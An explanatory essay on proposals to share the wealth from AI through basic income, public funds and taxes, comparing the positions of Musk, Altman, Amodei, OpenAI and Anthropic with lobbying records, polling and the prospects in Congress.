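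Neither Britain nor the EU has adopted a basic income as a response to AI. In January 2026 Jason Stockwood, a British investment minister, told the Financial Times that people in government were discussing one for workers who lose their jobs to AI, but that it was not official policy. EU member states run their own welfare systems. Campaigners who wanted the European Commission to propose basic incomes across the bloc collected fewer than 300,000 of the million signatures they needed by 2022.

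China's leaders promise "common prosperity", but in 2021 Xi Jinping warned against welfare that encourages laziness. China offers poorer countries help with AI training and technology, but not a share of the income from AI.

### Is there a duty to share across borders?

One argument for such a duty is that AI companies trained their models on the work of people everywhere. Senator Sanders justifies his bill this way and, according to the Chinese journalist 鲍 in *美国版“AI全民红利”？*, wrote that the wealth from AI must benefit all of humanity. But the bill would pay dividends only to people in the United States.

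The argument would still have a weakness if Congress widened the bill. About half of the text on the web is in English, and people who never learned to write contributed almost none of it. If each person's share matched their contribution, most of the money would go to rich countries. An equal share for everyone makes more sense if knowledge is a common inheritance, as Thomas Paine thought land was. Critics can reply that a landowner who fences a field keeps others out, while a model that learns from a blog doesn't stop anyone from reading it. But the model can then compete with the blogger for work, which matters more to someone who writes for a living.

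Some people abroad also worked on the models directly. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyans employed by the outsourcing company Sama took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text, which helped OpenAI make ChatGPT safer. One could argue that these workers were paid for their work and are owed nothing more. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). Sama did not blame AI, but the case shows that workers who help to build AI systems have no lasting claim on the money those systems make.

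Another argument is that whoever gains from AI should compensate the people it harms. But competition harms people all the time. Philippine call centres, for example, took work from Americans without compensating them. Those Americans, though, could claim unemployment insurance and look for work in a rich economy. Mureithi (2026), in *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*, notes that Kenya, India, Nigeria and the Philippines have many workers exposed to AI and often lack comprehensive social protection.

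Philosophers disagree about whether the duty exists. John Rawls thought rich societies should help poor ones until they could run decent institutions of their own, but had no duty to keep evening out incomes after that. Charles Beitz argued that countries that trade with one another already form a single system of cooperation, so the rules for sharing its gains should cover everyone in it. AI strengthens Beitz's case, since one company can now do office work for many countries.

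Opponents of cash transfers also argue that poor countries will gain most from cheap AI itself. A Kenyan clinic could use a free model to help diagnose patients even if Kenya collects little tax. This is probably true for many people who keep their incomes, but workers who lose their jobs would still need money for rent.

### A global fund

No government has agreed to pay into the worldwide fund that the Windfall Trust originally had in mind. A tax of 1% of world output would raise about $1.2 trillion a year, which is only 40 cents a day for each person. If the fund paid only the poorer half of the world, each person there would get about 80 cents a day, close to what adults receive in the long-term Kenyan villages. The windfall clause would raise less. A company with a yearly profit of 2% of world output would owe about $30 per person.

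Rich countries gave $212 billion in official aid in 2024, less than a fifth of that $1.2 trillion. Since 1970 the UN has asked them to give 0.7% of national income, but only four did in 2024. A treaty might bind them more firmly, but the United States never ratified the 1982 Law of the Sea convention, which declared deep-sea minerals the common heritage of mankind and created an authority to share the proceeds.

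American plans for sharing AI wealth mostly leave out people in other countries. The Windfall Trust notes that Anthropic's economic framework deals with the US labour market. The Trust also describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to limit computing power and sell permits to use it. The sales would capture much of the wealth from AI, but the money would belong to the governments that issued the permits unless they agreed to share it.

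### Getting money to people

A fund would also need a way to get payments to people. According to the International Labour Organization, social protection covers 52% of the world's people but fewer than 10% of people in low-income countries. It calculates that guaranteeing everyone in those countries basic income security and healthcare would cost another 52% of their GDP every year, so they cannot close the gap from their own taxes.

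The technology for paying people is now less of an obstacle. Kenyans have sent money by text message since 2007, and GiveDirectly uses the same method to pay villagers. In 2020 Togo let people apply for pandemic aid from a basic mobile phone and paid hundreds of thousands of people within months. For part of the programme, researchers used phone records and satellite images to estimate who was poorest, because the government had no reliable list.

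These systems still leave people out. Around 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and many of the poorest share a phone or have none. In the Indian state of Jharkhand, some families lost subsidised food when the government began checking fingerprints against a national database. Paying people directly does not prevent theft either. In 2022 GiveDirectly's own staff in the Democratic Republic of Congo helped steal about $900,000 from more than 1,700 poor families by registering the phone numbers that received the payments.

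## What leaders have said, and what they have committed to

Any large payment, at home or abroad, would need the support of American politicians and probably of the few companies that expect to earn the money. The heads of those companies have talked about sharing income for about ten years without becoming more precise. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both once named a tax rate but no longer do, and Elon Musk has never named one.

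### Elon Musk

In 2016 Musk told CNBC that automation made a UBI fairly likely. At Britain's AI safety summit in 2023 he said people would get a high income instead of a basic one. Gioino reports that in July 2026 he told The Economist that money would not matter in 2036. On 6 December he promised a "universal epic income" within five to ten years, in a world where anyone could visit the moon or Mars.

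These forecasts are hard to reconcile. A federal cheque is useful only while money buys things, yet Musk expects money to lose its importance by 2036, which is also the latest date he gives for the epic income to arrive. His only explanation of how to fund it is that extra output would let the government issue the money safely.

He expects humanoid robots to produce that output. Tesla began early production of its Optimus robot in October and aims to make about 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. At that rate, building one for every American adult would take about 255 years, so the forecast depends on production growing many times over after 2027.

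Musk also says that a contractor who managed 20 robots could earn 20 times as much. That might work for the first contractor to try it. But if a town has enough work for 20 contractors and each brings 20 robots, they will offer 20 times as much work as the town wants, and prices will collapse.

Some of these statements could hurt people who believe them. Rajan (2026), in *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*, quotes Musk's claim that there will be no poverty and so "no need to save money". A 40-year-old who believed this and stopped saving $500 a month would have about $78,000 less at 50, assuming a 5% return. According to Stanciuc, when a reporter at the White House brought up people without jobs in September, Musk replied that jobs had always changed. People who think a universal income will be unnecessary usually make the same argument.

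### Sam Altman

In 2016, when Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he announced a study of basic income that became the trial in Texas and Illinois. His 2021 essay proposed the 2.5% tax on large companies and land. In 2023 he and his co-founders launched Worldcoin, which scans people's irises to prove that they are human and gives them digital tokens. They suggested it might one day help distribute a basic income funded by AI. Kenya suspended the project within two weeks of the launch over privacy concerns.

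Altman then moved away from cash. On a podcast in May 2024 he wondered whether everyone might get a share of a future AI model's computing power, which they could use, sell or give away. In a 2025 interview with the comedian Theo Von, which Rajan quotes, he said he used to be excited about UBI but now preferred "universal basic wealth", because people would own something that grew in value. Knight reports that by May 2026 Altman favoured either "universal basic compute" or a public wealth fund.

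A share of computing power would be a risky substitute for a wage. Suppose each person could use or sell a billion tokens a year, and tokens sold for $1 per million. The share would be worth $1,000 a year. If better chips cut the price by 90%, it would be worth $100. Its owner could still use the tokens, which might do more useful work, but selling them would bring in less money for rent. Shares in AI companies would hold their value better if the companies could turn cheaper computing into higher profits.

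Altman has a sound reason for preferring ownership: a fixed payment would fall behind in a fast-growing economy. But his 2021 plan already proposed giving people a stake in companies, and it specified the tax and roughly what each adult would get. He still favors the idea but no longer gives such figures. The closest he has come to a new one is the 5% stake in OpenAI that the company discussed with the government in July.

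### Dario Amodei

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that a large UBI might be part of the answer, but probably only a small part. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, and at about the same time he suggested a 3% token tax. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he supported progressive taxation and warned other billionaires that if they did not back a well-designed tax, they would get a badly designed one.

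In his June 2026 essay, Amodei puts long-term income support after two other steps: better statistics on job losses and incentives for employers to keep workers. He would accept the waste such incentives cause, because he expects AI to make the economy productive enough to afford it. He fears the economy could get stuck with extremely fast growth and extreme inequality, in which case the difficulty would be sharing wealth rather than producing growth.

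The essay also suggests reaching people through investment accounts. It gives no rates for its taxes on companies and capital gains, so a reader can't calculate what Anthropic would pay, as they could under the 3% token tax.

### Other technology leaders

Few other leaders have been specific. Rajan recalls that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told Harvard graduates in 2017 that society should explore a UBI to give everyone a cushion to try new things. Jack Dorsey, who then ran Twitter, gave $3 million to city programmes in 2020, enough to pay 500 people $500 a month for a year. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, rejected the idea in June 2025, writing that a world in which people stopped working and lived on government benefits was a fantasy of the left and would not happen.

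### OpenAI's twenty ideas

OpenAI published its paper on industrial policy in April 2026. As OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarizes it, eleven of the ideas concern the economy and nine concern safety and the government's use of AI. Several bear directly on income:

- The Public Wealth Fund would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings.
- Existing programmes, such as unemployment insurance and food aid, would get the capacity to work at scale. Extra cash, training and wage insurance would then start automatically when disruption passed set thresholds.
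- "Efficiency dividends" would turn productivity gains into better pay, better benefits or shorter hours. If AI let a team do five days' work in four, its members might get the fifth day off on full pay.
- Benefits such as healthcare and pensions would follow workers from job to job.

An efficiency dividend helps only people who still have an employer, so the fund and the safety net would have to support everyone else. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes OpenAI suggesting higher taxes on corporate income, the largest capital gains and "sustained AI-driven returns". OpenAI also mentions a possible tax tied to automation. These taxes would fall partly on OpenAI and its shareholders, an unusual thing for a company to suggest, but OpenAI gives no rates.

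OpenAI calls the ideas "a starting point for discussion". It offered research grants and fellowships of up to $100,000, along with up to $1 million in credits for its models, and planned discussions at a new workshop in Washington. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and stopped accepting more. At the annualized revenue reported for November, OpenAI takes in $100,000 in about a minute. Small grants can still pay for useful research, but they cost the company almost nothing and don't commit it to act on the findings.

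### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic sorts its proposals by how high unemployment rises. They are most detailed where the damage is mildest.

At about 5% unemployment, it would extend investment accounts to all working-age adults over time, make it easier to enter licensed occupations, and give tax credits to companies that move workers into new roles instead of laying them off. It also proposes wage insurance, under which someone who lost a $60,000 job and took one at $45,000 might, for example, get half the difference, $7,500 a year, for a limited time. Anthropic notes that an American study found this helped people back into work, while results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

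At about 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance automatically and under the same rules in every state. People who had used up their benefits, and young people who could not find a first job, would get monthly payments. Those who took jobs in fields short of workers, such as elder care, would get more. Anthropic would also support regulation to slow the replacement of workers, provided that it applied to every company, because a company that slowed down alone would lose its customers to rivals.

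If unemployment rose above its historical peaks, benefits would last longer and move towards a common floor. A former lawyer and a former receptionist would start on different benefits but eventually receive the same amount. This is the clearest route to a basic income in either company's paper, although people with jobs would get nothing from it. A UBI, a sovereign wealth fund and new taxes, including a token tax, appear only as candidates for further research. Anthropic says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" but does not say how large that share would be.

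It is also unclear when the top tier would begin, because the peak in US unemployment could mean 10.8% (1982), 14.8% (April 2020) or about 25% (1933). In Anthropic's extreme scenario, unemployment reaches only 11.9%, although a large part of national income shifts to owners. That scenario would reach the top tier, which deals with the distribution of wealth, only if the peak means the 1982 figure. Anthropic sets no trigger level for the other signals it mentions, such as wages and the labour share.

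### The answers so far

The table compares these positions with the five questions a plan must answer. "Specified" means there is enough detail to calculate or draft something, and "named" means there is only an idea.

| Position | When payments start | How much | Who pays | Through what channel | What prevents cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2026 | Named: within 5 to 10 years | Absent | Named: the government, with new money | Named: federal cheques | Absent |
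| Altman, 2021 | Named: within a decade | Specified: about $13,500 a year | Specified: 2.5% tax on large companies and land | Specified: a fund paying every adult | Named: a constitutional amendment on the tax |
| Altman, 2026 | Absent | Absent | Named: AI companies, through shares | Named: a public fund or computing power | Absent |
| Amodei, 2026 | Named: if demand for labour falls permanently | Absent | Named: company or capital gains taxes | Named: a UBI or investment accounts | Absent |
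| OpenAI's paper | Named: thresholds without numbers | Absent | Named: taxes on capital and AI returns | Named: a fund and existing programmes | Absent |
| Anthropic's framework | Specified for the first two tiers, named for the third | Absent | Named: several taxes | Specified for unemployment insurance, named for the rest | Absent |

None of the current positions includes an amount or any protection against cancellation. The most complete row describes a five-year-old plan that Altman no longer promotes. Sanders's bill at least specifies how much stock companies would hand over and who would manage it.

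### Tax bills and existing benefits

OpenAI has suggested higher taxes on AI, but it has also asked for lower ones. In October 2025 it urged the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, server makers and suppliers of electrical grid equipment. If the whole cost of a $10 billion data centre qualified, the credit would cost the government $3.5 billion, more than twice what a 3% token tax would raise in a year from all of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI argued that the credit would make borrowing cheaper and attract private investment. A government could sensibly subsidize construction now and tax profits later, but OpenAI has not proposed a specific tax to match the subsidy it requested.

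Musk has opposed taxes on great wealth. In 2021, when Senate Democrats proposed to tax billionaires on gains they had not yet cashed in, he wrote that the government would eventually run out of other people's money and come for everyone else's. He also said he would pay more than $11 billion in tax for that year. He argues that governments invest money badly. His cheques would avoid that problem because households would choose how to spend them, but somebody would still have to give up the goods and services they bought.

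Musk's record on existing benefits is harder to square with his promise. In early 2025 he was the leading figure in DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, and called Social Security the biggest Ponzi scheme of all time. The Social Security Administration planned to cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000, though it would be the obvious body to pay out a universal income. Musk said that DOGE was removing waste and fraud, and that legitimate recipients would receive more.

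He was right that Social Security mostly pays today's pensioners with today's contributions, which becomes harder as the population ages. But a universal high income would depend even more on current output, and it would not be based on a record of contributions. According to Gioino, he said in December that removing all waste would still not save the government from bankruptcy because of low birth rates and the cost of benefits for older people.

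The largest recent change to benefits came in the tax law that Trump signed in July 2025. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would leave about 10 million more people without health insurance by 2034 and cut federal food aid by almost $190 billion over ten years. Musk attacked the bill, but mainly because it added to the national debt. Nine months later, OpenAI said it wanted food aid and other programmes to work fully during an AI transition. It could easily act on that by lobbying Congress to restore the money.

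### Elections and lobbying

The AI industry has spent heavily on elections, mostly to influence how governments regulate AI. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million, and its first backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. It favours a single, light set of national rules, and its supporters say that fifty different state laws would slow American companies and help China. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

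Neither group made income payments its main cause. Anthropic's gift was a tenth of the $200 million it has committed to economic research, whereas the backers of Leading the Future have put far more into elections than OpenAI has offered for work on its policy ideas. When Altman met Sanders in June, Sanders asked for half the companies' stock and objected to the industry's election spending. Sanders's spokesman said Altman made no commitment on either (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting*). Altman called the meeting great and said that he and Sanders did not agree on everything.

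Direct lobbying is cheaper and harder to judge. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. US law requires companies to report how much they spend and which bills they discuss, but not which side they take. A company could praise a public dividend in an essay while lobbying senators against the tax that funds it, and no one could tell from its disclosure forms. Companies could publish their position on each bill at no cost.

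### Do the promises delay action?

Critics think the promises are meant to calm people. Workers who expect an income anyway have less reason to demand a tax, a union contract or limits on automation now, while they can still strike. If the income never comes, they will have given up their bargaining power for nothing. Salvaggio notes that OpenAI released its paper while it faced growing competition and was preparing to sell shares to the public, a time when a reputation for responsibility would be valuable.

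OpenAI's record on regulation gives critics some reason for suspicion. In 2023, while Altman toured the world calling for AI regulation, Time reported that the company had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI law. Anthropic's conduct fits the theory less well. In June 2025 Amodei wrote publicly against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate then rejected 99 to 1. Anthropic also supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI developers to disclose more about safety.

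If the aim was to calm people, it has not worked. The public has become more worried, and the leaders have added to the worry by predicting mass unemployment. Metz and Ghaffary (2026) report in *OpenAI Advocates Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending for New AI Era* that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, defended its paper by arguing that, as a company, you cannot "wave your hands" about coming changes without offering solutions.

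AI companies also have a selfish reason to want people to have money. In *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, Mureithi (2026) cites the futurist Martin Ford's argument that if jobs no longer give consumers buying power, something else must. But a company benefits from such payments even when others fund them. A firm that sells 1% of the goods people buy would get back about one cent in sales for each dollar it gave them. So companies can sincerely want a universal income and still resist paying for it.

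Their defenders add that companies cannot pass laws, and that it would be alarming if they could. This explains why no company has started a national programme, but companies often draft legislation for Congress to consider. In June, alongside Amodei's essay, Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing advanced models that would let the government block dangerous ones. It released only a framework on jobs. Anthropic can reply that the dangers of its models are already visible and mass unemployment is not.

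A plan can include numbers without a forecast, although uncertainty is the best reason for not naming a sum. For example, a company could support a tax on profits that collected half of any fall in the labour share below 55% of GDP and paid out the revenue equally. If the share stayed at 59%, the tax would raise nothing. If it fell to 45.2%, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, the tax would raise 4.9% of GDP, or about $6,000 per adult in today's economy.

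Being specific also carries political risk, as the fall in South Korean shares after the citizens' dividend proposal suggests. An American executive who proposed a 10% tax would alarm investors, while rivals could stay quiet and benefit. Companies could reduce that risk by proposing a rate together. Amodei suggested 3%, and Anthropic has become one of the most valuable companies in the world, so an executive can name a figure without obvious damage to the business.

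### What the public wants

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, although 52% thought the harm and good were equal.

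People distrust the government too. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* measures net trust, the share who trust an institution to use AI responsibly minus the share who do not. AI companies scored −14 and the federal government −28. People earning over $100,000 gave AI companies +11, while those earning under $50,000 gave them −22, so the people who would most need a payment trust the companies least. CBS News reports that two-thirds of Americans doubt that government policy will ensure AI is used appropriately. These questions are about AI, and many respondents may still trust the government to pay a pension on time.

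Americans expect AI to make the economy grow but not create jobs, according to an October survey of more than 7,300 adults (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*). Overall sentiment about AI scored 42 out of 100.

That does not make a UBI the obvious choice. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 45% favoured a federal payment of $1,000 a month to every adult and 54% opposed it. Making AI companies pay is more popular. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a survey in which 69% supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund. The survey may have sampled employees rather than all adults, and few respondents are likely to have considered the legal obstacles or the size of the dividend.

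A much larger survey, *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), tested how well such support holds up against criticism. CSAIP, a group that wants the gains from AI to reach all Americans, worked with the pollster Blue Rose Research on 79 policies, some aimed at AI and others general. Respondents read short arguments for and against each policy and then had to choose a side. Sixty-one policies still had more supporters than opponents, and the twelve most popular won by at least 40 points, or 70% to 30%. Most of the policies were progressive, and reading a few sentences of argument is a much weaker test than a real campaign.

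Policies on jobs and training were significantly more popular with the public than those on taxes, income support or ownership. Technology leaders have mostly offered a payment or a share to people whose jobs have gone. Anthropic's milder tiers are closer to what the public prefers, because most of their measures help people stay in work or return to it.

### What the new Congress might take up

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Trump remains president until January 2029. The Senate can pass a tax with a simple majority under a special budget procedure, but Trump could veto it, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. Large new taxes on AI companies or their owners are therefore unlikely in the next two years unless he changes his mind.

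Public ownership has better prospects because it appeals to both sides. Trump has said that his voters and Sanders's are not far apart on economics, and his administration has taken a 10% stake in the chip maker Intel. Stan reports that it has also taken a stake in IBM. But any deal Trump signed would probably be much closer to the small, voluntary transfers he has discussed than to the 50% Sanders has proposed.

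Congress could take some useful steps without settling that argument. In November 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Mark Warner proposed that large employers report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department, which would help show when payments should start. Congress could also modernize unemployment insurance and extend children's investment accounts to adults, which would be consistent with both company papers. Its committees can hold hearings without the president's consent, and could ask executives under oath what tax rate they would accept and which bills their lobbyists have opposed.

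Congress could also bargain with AI companies, many of which want one federal law to replace the growing number of state laws. A bipartisan framework released in June would have temporarily overridden many of those state laws. Democrats could refuse to pass such a law unless it also required AI companies to pay into a public fund.
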